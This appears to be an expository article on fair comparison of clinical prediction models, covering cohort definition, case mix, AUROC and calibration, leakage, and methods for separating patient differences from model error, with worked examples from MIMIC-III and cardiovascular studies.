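# Fair comparison of clinical prediction models with different features and patient cohorts

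## What is being compared when two clinical prediction models are compared

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's recorded data to estimate their risk of a defined outcome. The outcome may be a disease the patient already has or a future event, such as death or readmission. Some models are formulas short enough to work out on paper, and others are neural networks with thousands of fitted parameters. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) cites more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease, more than 400 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19. Very few reach routine use.

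Researchers who propose a new model usually compare it with an older one, the baseline, and report that the new one scores higher. The higher score may come from a better algorithm, but it may also come from richer data, more hours of work, patients whose outcomes are easier to predict, or luck. A fair comparison distinguishes between these explanations, starting with what goes into each model and what comes out.

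### From the raw record to a risk

One clinical prediction task is to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital from data recorded in the first 48 hours of intensive care. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2019) built a public version of this task in *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*, using MIMIC-III, a database of records from a single Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012. The raw record of a stay is a long list of events, each a measurement, observation or treatment.

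The researchers first excluded hospital admissions with several intensive care stays or a transfer between units, and all patients under 18, which left 42,276 stays. For the mortality task, they also excluded stays that were shorter than 48 hours or of unknown length, and stays with no observations in the window, which left 21,139. Of these, 2,797 (13.23%) ended in death. The remaining patients form a cohort, the group a model is trained or tested on, defined by inclusion rules, place, period and time of prediction. A cohort's case mix is the spread of patient characteristics and risk within it.

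Harutyunyan and colleagues then kept 17 variables, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, glucose and the Glasgow coma scale, a bedside score of consciousness. Even this step takes work, because body weight alone is recorded in the database under eight codes, in kilograms, pounds and ounces.

A logistic regression cannot take a heart-rate curve of arbitrary length as input, so the researchers turned each curve into a fixed set of numbers. They used seven time windows: the whole series, the first 10%, 25% and 50%, and the last 50%, 25% and 10%. In each window they computed the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew (how lopsided the values are) and number of measurements. Heart rate becomes 7 × 6 = 42 numbers, and the 17 variables together become 17 × 7 × 6 = 714. Each number is a feature, which is any single input to a model, recorded or computed. For example, one feature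 is the minimum systolic pressure over the last 25% of the series, which is the last 12 hours of a 48-hour record. Computing features from recorded values, by hand or by program, is called feature engineering.

Where a window held no measurement, the researchers filled the gap with the average from the training patients. They then put all features on a common scale and fitted

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₇₁₄x₇₁₄))),

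where the x's are the features and the b's are weights estimated from the data. Logistic regression is the learner here, the type of algorithm fitted to the features.

The same researchers also trained long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) on the task. An LSTM is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a set of internal numbers from each step to the next. The input for each hour was the last value of each variable in that hour. If a variable had no measurement in an hour, the researchers used its previous value, or a preset normal value if there was none. A flag marked whether each value was measured or filled in. With each of the five categorical variables encoded as several numbers, the input had 76 numbers per hour.

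Such a network is compact only in that it takes few input variables. Over 48 hours it receives 48 × 76 = 3,648 numbers, five times as many as the regression. The best mortality network in YerevaNN's *MIMIC-III Benchmarks* (2017), the code release for the benchmark, has layers of only 16 units, but a single plain layer of that size with 76 inputs needs 5,888 weights, compared with the regression's 714. Both models start from the same 17 variables, so "a few variables against hundreds of features" can describe two treatments of identical information.

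Either route can introduce leakage, which is information in training or in the inputs that would not be available when a real prediction is made. MIMIC-III's diagnosis codes can easily cause it because they carry no timestamps. A code for septic shock may describe the second day of the stay or the twentieth, so a model that takes it as an input at hour 48 may be using information from later in the stay.

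### Scoring the risks

The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For yes-or-no outcomes, it equals the c-statistic, the probability that the model assigns a higher predicted risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it.

In an invented example of ten patients, three died, and the model had given them risks of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.15. The seven survivors had risks of 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. Pairing every death with every survivor gives 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The patient at 0.70 ranks above all seven survivors, the one at 0.40 above six, and the one at 0.15 above four. The model therefore ranks 17 of the 21 pairs correctly, which is an AUROC of 0.81. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

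Many papers also report the AUPRC, the area under the precision-sensitivity curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. The AUPRC depends on how common the outcome is. A model that ranks patients at random scores about 0.13 when 13% of patients die and about 0.05 when 5% do, so AUPRCs from cohorts with different death rates cannot be compared directly.

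Neither number measures calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk of death will die. The ten risks above add up to 2.5 expected deaths, against three observed. Halving every risk would leave the ranking and the AUROC of 0.81 unchanged, but would lower the expected deaths to 1.25. In the MIMIC-III benchmark, the logistic regression consistently overestimated the risk of death, while the LSTMs looked reasonably calibrated. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that a standard rescaling of the regression's outputs would correct this.

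A model's score also depends on which patients it is tested on. A model tested on the patients it was fitted to looks better than it is. Collins and colleagues showed this by fitting models for death after trauma with 14 predictors, ten of them pure noise. The model fitted to all 20,207 patients had an AUROC of 0.815. Models fitted to small samples had AUROCs from 0.7 to just under 1 when tested on those same samples.

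Internal validation avoids this by testing on held-out patients from the population the model was developed on. Harutyunyan and colleagues held out 15% of patients for testing and used part of the training data to choose each model's settings. A shared split is a fixed division into training, validation and test sets that all compared models use.

External validation tests an unchanged model on patients from another place or period. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack, which was developed on 2,188 patients from the western United States and then applied to 38,642 others from the same trial. The model ranked patients well (AUROC 0.81), and observed deaths matched expected deaths almost exactly overall (a ratio of 1.01). However, it overestimated risk by between 0.05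 and 0.3 among patients with predicted risks above 0.3.

### An invented comparison

Suppose a team publishes a compact deep learning model that predicts in-hospital death with an AUROC of 0.860 on cohort A. As a baseline, the team cites an earlier paper in which gradient boosting on hundreds of engineered features reached 0.830 on cohort B. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. The team concludes that its model removes the need for feature engineering and improves AUROC by 0.030.

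Some published papers come close to ranking models by AUROCs from different cohorts. In *Benchmarking machine learning models on multi-centre eICU critical care dataset*, Sheikhalishahi, Balaraman and Osmani (2019) trained recurrent networks on 20 variables from a database covering 208 American hospitals, and remarked that their AUROCs "compare favourably" with those from MIMIC-III. Literature reviews also make this kind of ranking easy. *Real-time mortality prediction in the Intensive Care Unit* lists AUROCs of 0.840, 0.812, 0.866 and 0.848 from four studies in one paragraph. The 0.812 comes from a refinement of the method that scored 0.840, by the same researchers. Ranking by AUROC would suggest that the refinement made the method worse, but in its own study it beat an established severity score, which had an AUROC of 0.702.

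The patients are the most obvious difference between A and B. Dropping the three lowest-risk survivors from the ten patients above lowers the model's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.67, with 8 of 12 pairs ordered correctly, even though none of its predictions change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that the more alike the patients are, the harder it is to separate them by risk. Studies that share a database can still have different cohorts. Like Harutyunyan and colleagues, *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours in MIMIC-III. But it used only admissions from 2008 to 2012 and required that the patient be alive at 48 hours, and it mentions no minimum stay in intensive care. Its cohort had 1,716 deaths in 19,714 admissions,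 a rate of 8.7%, compared with 13.2% for Harutyunyan and colleagues.

Models can also differ in the outcome they predict and when they predict it. "Mortality" can mean death in the unit, in the hospital or within 30 days. The length of the observation window matters as well. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues tested the same type of network on the same 30,680 patients and found an AUROC of 0.837 with 24 hours of data and 0.866 with 48 hours. That difference is nearly as large as the gap in the invented example. Even careful papers use unequal windows. In the MIMIC-III benchmark, the traditional severity scores use the first 24 hours of data, while the models compared with them use 48.

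Two models' features can differ both in the variables used and in how those variables are processed. When Sheikhalishahi and colleagues removed the seven categorical variables, including the admission diagnosis and the coma scale, their model's 48-hour AUROC fell from 0.866 to 0.812. In the invented case, we cannot tell whether the network on cohort A had a strong predictor that was not recorded in cohort B.

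The headline attributes the difference in performance to the learner, which may explain some of it. On the same patients and the same 20 variables, Sheikhalishahi and colleagues measured 0.823 for logistic regression and 0.866 for the recurrent network. But their description of the regression includes no window statistics like the 714 above, so the result doesn't show how a recurrent network compares with a baseline that has them.

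Effort is harder to see because papers seldom report it in detail. It consists of a tuning budget and a feature engineering budget. The tuning budget is the number of settings tried for a model before choosing the reported one. The feature engineering budget is the labour, clinical knowledge, computing and candidate features used to build the inputs. When a team copies its baseline's score from an older paper, the comparison also reflects any difference between that paper's budgets and its own.

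Even if everything else matches, two models' scores can differ by chance. If cohorts A and B each had a test set the size of the MIMIC-III benchmark's, with 3,236 stays and about 13% deaths, the usual approximation for the sampling error of an AUROC would put a 95% margin of about ±0.034 on the difference between the two scores. The gap of 0.030 is within that margin. Testing both models on the same patients narrows the margin, because an unusually easy sample raises both scores, but some uncertainty remains. Harutyunyan and colleagues resampled their test set 10,000 times and counted how often one model beat another. On the mortality task, most differences between their models were not statistically significant, which they attributed to the small test set.

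### Which system, and which component

Papers with a table like the invented one tend to use one number to answer two questions. A hospital wants to know which complete system would give better risk estimates for its own patients, while a researcher wants to know which component, such as the network, the inputs or the tuning, caused the difference.

The hospital can answer its question directly by running both systems on a matched cohort, exactly as they would run in practice, and comparing their discrimination and calibration. A matched cohort means the same patients, selected by the same inclusion rules, prediction times and outcome definition, for every model compared. The test is valid even if one system has 714 features and the other 17 variables, or if one was tuned for a year and the other for a week, because the hospital would be installing the whole system, with whatever tuning it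 had received. The result is specific to that hospital and can go out of date. If the two systems performed equally well, the hospital might reasonably pick the one with fewer variables to connect and maintain. The published scores of 0.860 and 0.830 do not answer even the hospital's question, since no hospital has run both systems on the same patients.

The researcher's question is out of reach of any single comparison in which several things changed together. If the gap were simply a sum, it would read

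0.030 = patients + outcome and timing + features + learner + effort + chance,

which is one equation with six unknowns. A friendlier cohort worth 0.040 and a network that is worse by 0.010 fit it perfectly well. Matching the cohort removes the first two terms and leaves the rest tangled. The terms need not even add up, because the value of one component can depend on another. A table of window minima and maxima may help a regression a great deal and a recurrent network hardly at all, if the network can learn to track a maximum for itself.

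In the MIMIC-III benchmark, every model used the same patients, 17 variables and data split. The LSTMs beat the linear models on all four tasks, though on mortality only three of the six LSTM variants did so significantly. This is a fair comparison of whole systems, meaning models together with their input features, for patients like those in the Boston hospital that supplied the data. It does not isolate the value of recurrence, because the linear models received summary statistics over time windows while the LSTMs received hourly values. Harutyunyan and colleagues also expected more complex feature engineering to improve the linear models.

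The same limit applies to the comparison between two of their networks. Their "channel-wise" LSTM, which passes each variable through its own small network before combining them, beat the standard LSTM on all four tasks. It differs from the standard one in three ways: it groups each variable with its missing-value flag, processes the series backwards as well as forwards, and has an extra layer. The researchers did not run an extensive ablation study, which would remove one part at a time to show which of these differences produced the gain.

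## How the choice of patients changes a model's score

A model's AUROC depends on the patients it is tested on. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) tested a neural network for predicting death in intensive care on patients from many American hospitals. Its AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.87 depending on the type of unit, and that of gradient boosting ranged from 0.79 to 0.86. The models were the same in every unit, but the patients differed, and so did how often staff measured them. Each range spans 0.07, more than twice the gap of 0.030 in the invented comparison of cohorts A and B. The ranking also varied by unit type. The network beat gradient boosting in seven of the eight types but lost in neurological units, by 0.810 to 0.837.

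### The spread of risk

A case that can be solved by hand shows why a model's score can change when the model does not. In a logistic regression, the sum L = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … is the patient's predicted log-odds. A risk of 50% is a log-odds of 0, and a risk of 12% is about −2. Suppose the model is correct, so that every patient's true risk equals the predicted risk. Suppose also that L is normally distributed with mean μ₁ among patients with the outcome and mean μ₀ among patients without it, and that both groups have the same standard deviation, s.

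Bayes' rule gives the true log-odds of a patient with the value L. They equal the log-odds of the outcome in the whole cohort, plus the logarithm of the ratio between the two normal densities at L. Because the model is correct, they also equal L itself:

L = log(π/(1 − π)) + ((L − μ₀)² − (L − μ₁)²) / (2s²),

where π is the share of patients with the outcome. Expanding the squares cancels L² and leaves L on the right with the coefficient (μ₁ − μ₀)/s². On the left its coefficient is 1. The two sides can agree for every patient only if

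μ₁ − μ₀ = s².

The spread of risk therefore fixes the distance between the two groups. For a random pair of patients, one with the outcome and one without, the difference in L has mean s² and variance 2s². The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(s²/(s√2)) = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With s = 1 the AUROC is Φ(0.707) = 0.760. With s = 1.5 it is Φ(1.061) = 0.856.

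Suppose a model's only feature is age, with a coefficient of 0.1 per year. The standard deviation of age within each outcome group is 10 years in one cohort (s = 1) and 15 years in another (s = 1.5). A 70-year-old gets the same correct predicted risk in both cohorts, but the AUROCs differ by 0.096. An upper age limit for inclusion could produce a difference like this.

Inverting the formula converts a published AUROC into a spread of risk, as *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* does with published summary data. The invented AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.860 correspond to s = 1.35 and s = 1.53. If both models were correct, a spread of risk only 13% wider in cohort A than in cohort B would account for the whole gap.

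Real log-odds are not exactly normal, so the formula is an approximation. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived it for a single predictor, with s as the predictor's coefficient times its standard deviation. They checked it on 9,298 patients admitted to Ontario hospitals with heart attacks. For a model predicting death within 30 days from 33 predictors, the formula gave an AUROC of 0.855, against an observed 0.853. For a model with age alone, it gave 0.790, against an observed 0.759. A version that allows the two groups to have different spreads gave 0.760 for the age model. Austin and Steyerberg think the formula worked well for the larger model because that model's log-odds were closer to normal than age is. In their simulations, the formula was very accurate for normal predictors up to an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90,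 and least accurate for predictors with a long right tail.

### How common the outcome is

The AUROC, Φ(s/√2), does not depend on π, the share of patients with the outcome. If two cohorts differ in π but have the same mix of patients within each outcome group, a model's AUROC is the same in both, but its precision differs.

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.8, where specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged. Among 1,000 patients of whom 5% have the outcome, it flags 40 of the 50 with the outcome and 190 of the 950 without. Precision is 40/230, or 17%. If 20% have the outcome, it flags 160 of 200 with it and 160 of 800 without, and precision is 50%. In general,

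precision = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

The AUPRC therefore also shifts with π, and this can matter even between two cohorts from the same database. The two MIMIC-III cohorts for predicting hospital death at 48 hours have death rates of 13.2% and 8.7%. This same model would have a precision of 38% in the first and 28% in the second, so a higher AUPRC on the first cohort would not be evidence of a better model.

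Real cohorts rarely differ in prevalence alone. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) describes when they might. Many diagnostic models predict a cause from its effects, such as a stroke from a brain scan. A stroke centre sees more strokes than a general hospital, but if strokes look the same on scans at both, only the prevalence differs. The model's AUROC then stays the same, but its predicted risks become inaccurate. Most prognostic models predict an effect from its causes, such as a later heart attack from age and cholesterol. Here the cohorts differ in their features, but patients with the same features have the same risk in either cohort. A correct model then stays calibrated while its AUROC changes, as in the example with age. Death in hospital is a prognostic outcome, so on this account we should expect a model's AUROC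 to change between cohorts, and the change is not a sign of a fault in the model.

Van Amsterdam tested the idea on 1,170 published external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The relative change in AUROC between development and validation varied 8.2 times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1). The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and van Amsterdam acknowledges that "diagnostic" and "prognostic" are crude proxies for the causal direction. The review also had no calibration data, so the half of the theory about calibration remains untested there.

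AUROCs can vary between cohorts even in ovarian cancer diagnosis, where they should be stable. In a study of 17 centres that Van Calster and colleagues describe, every model scored higher at specialist oncology centres (0.90 to 0.95), where 26% of tumours were malignant, than at other centres (0.85 to 0.93), where 10% were. Prognostic models do not reliably keep their calibration either. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a study of six surgical cohorts, calibration worsened as the cohorts grew less alike in their features and outcomes. Cohorts from different hospitals can differ in their features, the prevalence of the outcome and the relationship between features and outcome at the same time.

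### What counts as the outcome, and when the prediction is made

Cohorts can also differ in how staff decide whether a patient has the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies of delirium models, in which the incidence of delirium varied widely because the studies assessed it differently. Some used bedside questionnaires, others ward nurses' observations or later chart review, with checks once a day or more often. In another of their examples, seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. The same predictions would have a different AUROC against each radiologist's labels.

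Treatment can also lower a model's score. If doctors identify the patients at highest risk and treat them effectively, some of the predicted deaths do not happen. The model then ranks patients less accurately, even if its predicted risks were correct for untreated patients.

The time of prediction affects which patients are included. Only patients still in the unit at hour 48 can receive a prediction then, and this rule halved the cohort of the MIMIC-III benchmark. Predicting at hour 24 instead brings back everyone who died or went home on the second day, which changes the spread of risk. AUROCs at 24 and 48 hours therefore come from different patients as well as different amounts of data, unless the researchers use the same patients for both.

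A model's score can rise when researchers choose the prediction time by counting back from the event. They may, for example, use the record of each patient who died up to 12 hours before death. Survivors have no such event, so the researchers must choose another cut-off for them, perhaps discharge. The inputs then show dying patients near their sickest and survivors near their healthiest. If the model's predicted log-odds are normally distributed with the same standard deviation s in both groups, the AUROC is Φ(d/(s√2)), where d is the distance between the group means. In an invented case where d = 1 and s = 1 at a fixed hour after admission, the AUROC is 0.760. If counting back from death doubles d and leaves s unchanged, the AUROC becomes 0.921.

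No ward could reproduce the score of 0.921, because staff don't know which patients are 12 hours from death. A usable design sets the prediction time by something staff know at that moment, such as 24 hours after admission or six o'clock each morning. Two papers that use the same database, outcome and learning algorithm can still report very different scores solely because they set the prediction time differently.

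### Separating case mix from wrong coefficients

When a model's AUROC falls in a new cohort, either the patients are harder to tell apart or the model's coefficients are wrong for them. *External validity of risk models* (Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg, 2010) proposed benchmark values to separate these two effects and demonstrated them on two trials of patients with traumatic brain injury.

The main benchmark is the model-based c-statistic, the AUROC that the model would have in the new cohort if all its predicted risks were right. To compute it, researchers use the model to predict each new patient's risk, draw an artificial outcome with that probability, and calculate the AUROC of the predictions against the artificial outcomes. They repeat the draw at least 100 times to get a stable figure. For the ten invented patients on whom a model scored 0.81, the expected result is 0.83. Without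 the three patients at lowest risk it is 0.78, so the narrower mix would lower the AUROC by 0.05 even if every predicted risk were right. The calculation requires the complete model and the new patients' features, but not their real outcomes. It uses the model only to predict risks, so it works for neural networks as well as regressions.

Another benchmark is the AUROC after refitting the model's coefficients in the new cohort. It shows roughly how well the same predictors could perform there with the best coefficients, but it requires enough observed outcomes from that cohort to fit a model.

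Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, checked the benchmarks on simulated data, where they knew the truth. They gave every patient one normally distributed predictor, fitted a logistic regression in a development set and tested it in a validation set. The median AUROCs over 1,000 simulations, with 200 patients in each set, were as follows.

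| Validation set compared with development set | AUROC at development | AUROC at validation | Model-based benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same spread, same true coefficient | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Spread 1.5 times as wide, true coefficient 2 instead of 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Spread 0.75 times as wide, same true coefficient | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the middle row, the coefficient was wrong for the new patients, but the AUROC stayed the same because the wider spread made up for the weaker predictor (3 × 1 = 2 × 1.5). The loss was visible only by comparison with the benchmark of 0.96. In the bottom row, the AUROC fell even though the model was correct.

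Nieboer and colleagues ran a permutation test on the same data. The test repeatedly shuffles patients between the two sets and refits the model, then flags the real validation AUROC if it is unusually low compared with those from the shuffled data. It did so in 2% of simulations in the middle row, where the model had a wrong coefficient, and in 39% in the bottom row, where the model was correct.

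The same researchers then developed a model for death within six months of a traumatic brain injury, using age, a motor score and the reaction of the pupils. It had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial that supplied the development data and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. Two of those studies had similar scores, 0.68 and 0.69, but different benchmarks, 0.69 and 0.74. In the first, the score fell because the patients were more alike than at development. In the second, the patients were more varied than at development, so the score should have risen. In another study the model scored 0.85 against a benchmark of 0.73, because its predictors were more strongly related to death there than its coefficients implied.

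A benchmark would also help interpret a result in *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults*. A model for predicting falls had an AUROC of 0.825 in the older patients it was developed on, 0.777 in working-age users of mental health services, and 0.696 among those with learning disabilities. The researchers suggest that the model may need new predictors for this last group. That may be right, but a narrower range of predicted risks in the group would also lower the AUROC.

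In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (2015), Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues measure how similar the two cohorts are before validating the model. They pool the patients from both cohorts and fit a "membership model", a logistic regression that uses the predictors and the outcome to predict which cohort each patient came from. If its AUROC is near 0.5, the two cohorts are practically interchangeable. They also compare the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds that the original model assigns in each cohort. They then test the original model's discrimination and calibration as usual, and use the cohort comparison to interpret the results.

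Their example was a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, developed on 1,295 primary care patients with an AUROC of 0.79. They tested it on three other cohorts:

- Among 791 primary care patients, the membership model scored only 0.56, so the cohorts were much alike. The thrombosis model's AUROC was 0.76, and its risks were systematically too high.
- Among 1,028 other primary care patients, the membership model scored 0.71 and the log-odds were more spread out. The AUROC rose to 0.82.
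- Among 1,756 hospital patients, the membership model scored 0.68 and the log-odds were again more spread out. The AUROC rose to 0.85, although the predicted risks were too low.

One model's score rose by 0.06 when it was tested, unchanged, on hospital patients. That is twice the gap between the network and gradient boosting in the invented example. Debray and colleagues had expected a gain because the hospital patients varied more, but the predictors' effects also differed in that cohort, so the wider spread may not explain the whole gain. A researcher who tested a new model on the hospital patients and compared it with the old model's earlier score of 0.79 would have overstated the new model's advantage by 0.06.

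The framework needs patient-level data from the development cohort, which outside researchers often cannot get. Debray and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds. Where these are missing, they suggest reconstructing approximate patient records from published means and covariances. They also warn that cohorts may differ in important predictors that the model omits, and these differences would not show up in the membership model or the spread of the log-odds.

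A membership model can also correct the score. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* (2023) weights validation patients to resemble the development cohort, then computes the AUROC on the weighted patients. Debray's lecture slides, *Propensity-based standardization methods for prediction model research*, give the arithmetic. A patient's weight is the probability of belonging to the development cohort divided by the probability of belonging to the validation cohort, so a patient with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 gets a weight of 3. Each pair of patients then counts in the AUROC in proportion to the product of their weights. If the weighted AUROC returns to its development value, the difference in patients explains the change. If it stays low, the model's coefficients may be the cause.

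The researchers applied the method to eight thrombosis models in 12 external cohorts. Weighting reduced the variation in AUROC between cohorts, so case mix caused some of it. According to the slides on the same exercise, case mix explained most of the variation for a model with one predictor, but not for models with two or more.

In the researchers' simulations, the method gave unbiased AUROCs only when the membership model allowed curved relationships and "positivity" held, meaning that every kind of patient in the target population had some chance of appearing in the validation cohort. If a trial excluded everyone over 80, for example, weighting cannot make up for their absence. The membership model in the slides also includes the outcome as a variable. If such a model were fully flexible, the weighting would remove the changed predictor effects that the method should detect.

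Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, argue that a linear membership model misses complex differences between cohorts and that researchers need both datasets to refit it for every new cohort. They instead use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct a patient's data. An autoencoder trained on development patients reconstructs unfamiliar patients' data poorly, so the size of the error measures how unfamiliar a patient is. A hospital can use the trained autoencoder without receiving the development patients' records.

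One approach is to score the prediction model separately on familiar and unfamiliar patients. In Dutch registry data on deaths after a heart valve procedure, this revealed settings where the overall result was poor but performance on some subgroups matched the internal validation. It also revealed clinically relevant failures in a subgroup when overall scores were acceptable. This approach requires a threshold for which patients count as familiar. A poor result on familiar patients could mean that the model was overfitted or that the link between predictors and outcome has changed.

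Azizmalayeri and colleagues also insist that researchers first decide which population the score should describe, but many do not. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* reports a review of 90 validation publications in which about a third of the quantities the studies directly set out to estimate were vaguely defined.

Case-mix methods can't make the published scores from cohorts A and B comparable. A team with the records of cohort A can compute the network's benchmark there to judge whether 0.860 is a good score for those patients. To learn what gradient boosting would score on the same patients, the team must run it on them, and then no adjustment is needed. Case-mix methods are most useful for tracking one model's performance across several cohorts.

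### How much of a real drop the patients explain

Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, applied the model-based benchmark on a large scale. They took published models for acute coronary syndrome, heart failure and the prevention of cardiovascular disease, and looked for clinical trials with the right patients, variables and outcomes to test them on. They could test 104 of the 674 candidate models, in 158 pairings of model and trial. Most of the others could not be tested because the trials had not recorded the variables the models needed.

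The median AUROC fell from 0.76 at development to 0.64 at external validation. The median benchmark, which is the AUROC a model would have had in the trials if its predicted risks had been right, was 0.68. The drop from 0.76 to 0.68 therefore reflects the change in patients, and the remaining drop to 0.64 reflects errors in the models' predicted risks.

By these medians, differences in patients account for two thirds of the fall in AUROC, but Gulati and colleagues estimate about half. The medians can't establish the true share, because the development median covers only the 76 of 104 models with a reported AUROC, while the other two cover all 158 pairings. A difference between medians also need not equal the typical difference. Van Calster and colleagues attribute only one third of the fall to the patients. They treat 0.68 as the validation score after adjustment for patient characteristics,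 so they attribute the difference between 0.64 and 0.68 to the patients. Under Gulati and colleagues' definition of the benchmark, that difference is due to the models.

The share of the drop due to case mix also varied between groups of models. For acute coronary syndrome, the median AUROC was 0.76 at development, 0.71 for the benchmark and 0.70 at validation, so case mix explains about 0.05 of the 0.06 drop. Clinical experts who did not know the models' original AUROCs sorted the pairings of model and trial by how closely the trial resembled the development cohort. In closely related pairings, the models lost a median of 30% of the part of their AUROC above 0.5, and about two thirds of that loss was due to case mix. In distant pairings they lost 55%, about half of it due to case mix.

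These shares are large partly because trials admit patients by strict criteria, which makes trial patients more alike than the patients of an ordinary hospital. Gulati and colleagues expected lower AUROCs for that reason alone, so their figures can't be used to estimate the share in, say, two sets of hospital records.

The remainder, labelled "model invalidity", combines effects that the benchmark cannot separate. The median calibration slope was 0.64, where 1 is ideal, so the predicted risks were too extreme. This usually indicates overfitting at development, but it can also happen when predictors have weaker effects in the new patients, which is possible here because the trials came from older therapeutic eras. The study compares each model only with its own past performance, so it cannot show whether one learner is better than another. A change of patients lowered the expected score by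 about 0.08, and papers present new models based on smaller differences.

### Matching patients within the test set

Weighting makes one cohort resemble another, but matching can also be used within a single test set to make the patients with the outcome resemble those without it. The results of this kind of matching are harder to interpret. Van Calster and colleagues describe a deep network that predicted hip fractures from radiographs, using a collection of 17,587 images of 6,768 patients. On a random test set of 5,970 images, its AUROC was 0.78. The researchers then matched test patients with and without fractures on age, gender, body mass index, recent falls and pain, and the AUROC fell to 0.67. It fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched on the scanner's model and manufacturer and the priority of the order.

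Some of the network's performance above 0.52 was probably illusory, but not all of it. If a hospital sends its emergency patients to one particular scanner, a network can predict fractures from traces of that scanner in the image, without any sign of broken bone, and its predictions fail when the hospital buys a new machine. Age, however, is real information, because older people break their hips more often in any hospital. Matching on age removes that information and would lower an experienced doctor's score too. Order priority lies between the two. It reflects the suspicion of the clinician who requested the scan. That suspicion exists before the prediction, so using it is not leakage, but a network that picks it up tells the clinician little new.

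The relevant figure depends on how it will be used. A hospital with the same scanners and the same way of assigning patients to them could expect about 0.78, as long as neither changes. A researcher asking whether the network recognises fractures in the bone would use the matched figures. No hospital would get 0.52 in practice, because its patients with and without fractures will differ in age, pain or the scanner used.

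Matching patients by age and pain differs from using a matched cohort, which leaves the patients as varied as they are in practice. A network that scores 0.67 on patients matched by age and pain is not necessarily worse than one that scores 0.78 on unmatched patients. Even when two models are tested on the same matched patients, their ranking can mislead a hospital, because matching lowers the score of a model that makes good use of age more than the score of a model that ignores it.

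## What reviews of published comparisons have found

Many studies test two or more models on the same patients, so differences between cohorts don't distort the comparison. A systematic review can collect every such study on a topic, but the reviewers can't change how the comparisons were designed. Usually one team chose the new model, the baseline, the outcome and the patients. The reviewers can't strengthen a weak baseline, but they can look for patterns across many studies. If models tend to win when their own developers run the test, or when the study uses the outcome they were built for, the published scores depend on how the comparisons were set up as well as on the quality of the models.

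### Cardiovascular scores tested on the same people

Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues (2012), in *Comparisons of established risk prediction models for cardiovascular disease*, looked for such patterns among eight established scores that estimate a healthy person's risk of cardiovascular disease from factors such as age, smoking and blood pressure. They found 20 articles with 56 comparisons of two scores on the same people. Fifty involved a version of the Framingham risk score, the long-standing American score that newer ones are compared with. The other model had the higher AUROC in 37 of those 50.

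Most differences were small. In only 10 of the 56 comparisons (18%) was the better AUROC more than 5% higher than the worse one in relative terms (for example, 0.74 against 0.70). The invented gap between 0.830 and 0.860 is a relative difference of 3.6%, so it would not have counted. The ten larger differences were also inconsistent. The Framingham score did worse than SCORE, a European model, in two comparisons and better in two others. Against PROCAM, a German model, it did worse once and better three times. Authors reported confidence intervals for only 20 of the 56 pairs and tested the difference statistically for only two, so chance may explain many of the rankings.

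The scores also predict different outcomes. SCORE estimates the risk of dying from cardiovascular disease, and PROCAM the risk of an acute coronary event, so a study that counts only deaths gives SCORE an advantage. Of the 56 comparisons, 13 used the outcome that both models were built to predict, 11 used an outcome that neither was built to predict, and 32 used an outcome that suited only one of the two. In those 32, the model that the outcome suited had the higher AUROC 25 times (78%). We would expect about 16 if the outcome made no difference, and Siontis and colleagues put the probability of a split this uneven below 0.001. That probability is probably too low, because 44 of the 56 comparisons came from eight articles that analysed men and women separately, so the comparisons are not independent.

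Testing both models on the same people does not remove this advantage. The advantage is real for a clinic that wants to predict cardiovascular deaths, but it misleads a researcher who asks which risk factors or which formula work best. Siontis and colleagues compare using such a baseline to using a placebo in a drug trial, because both make it easy to claim superiority. Some models may also have had a geographic advantage. In 25 comparisons, the people tested came from the same place as the people used to develop at least one of the models.

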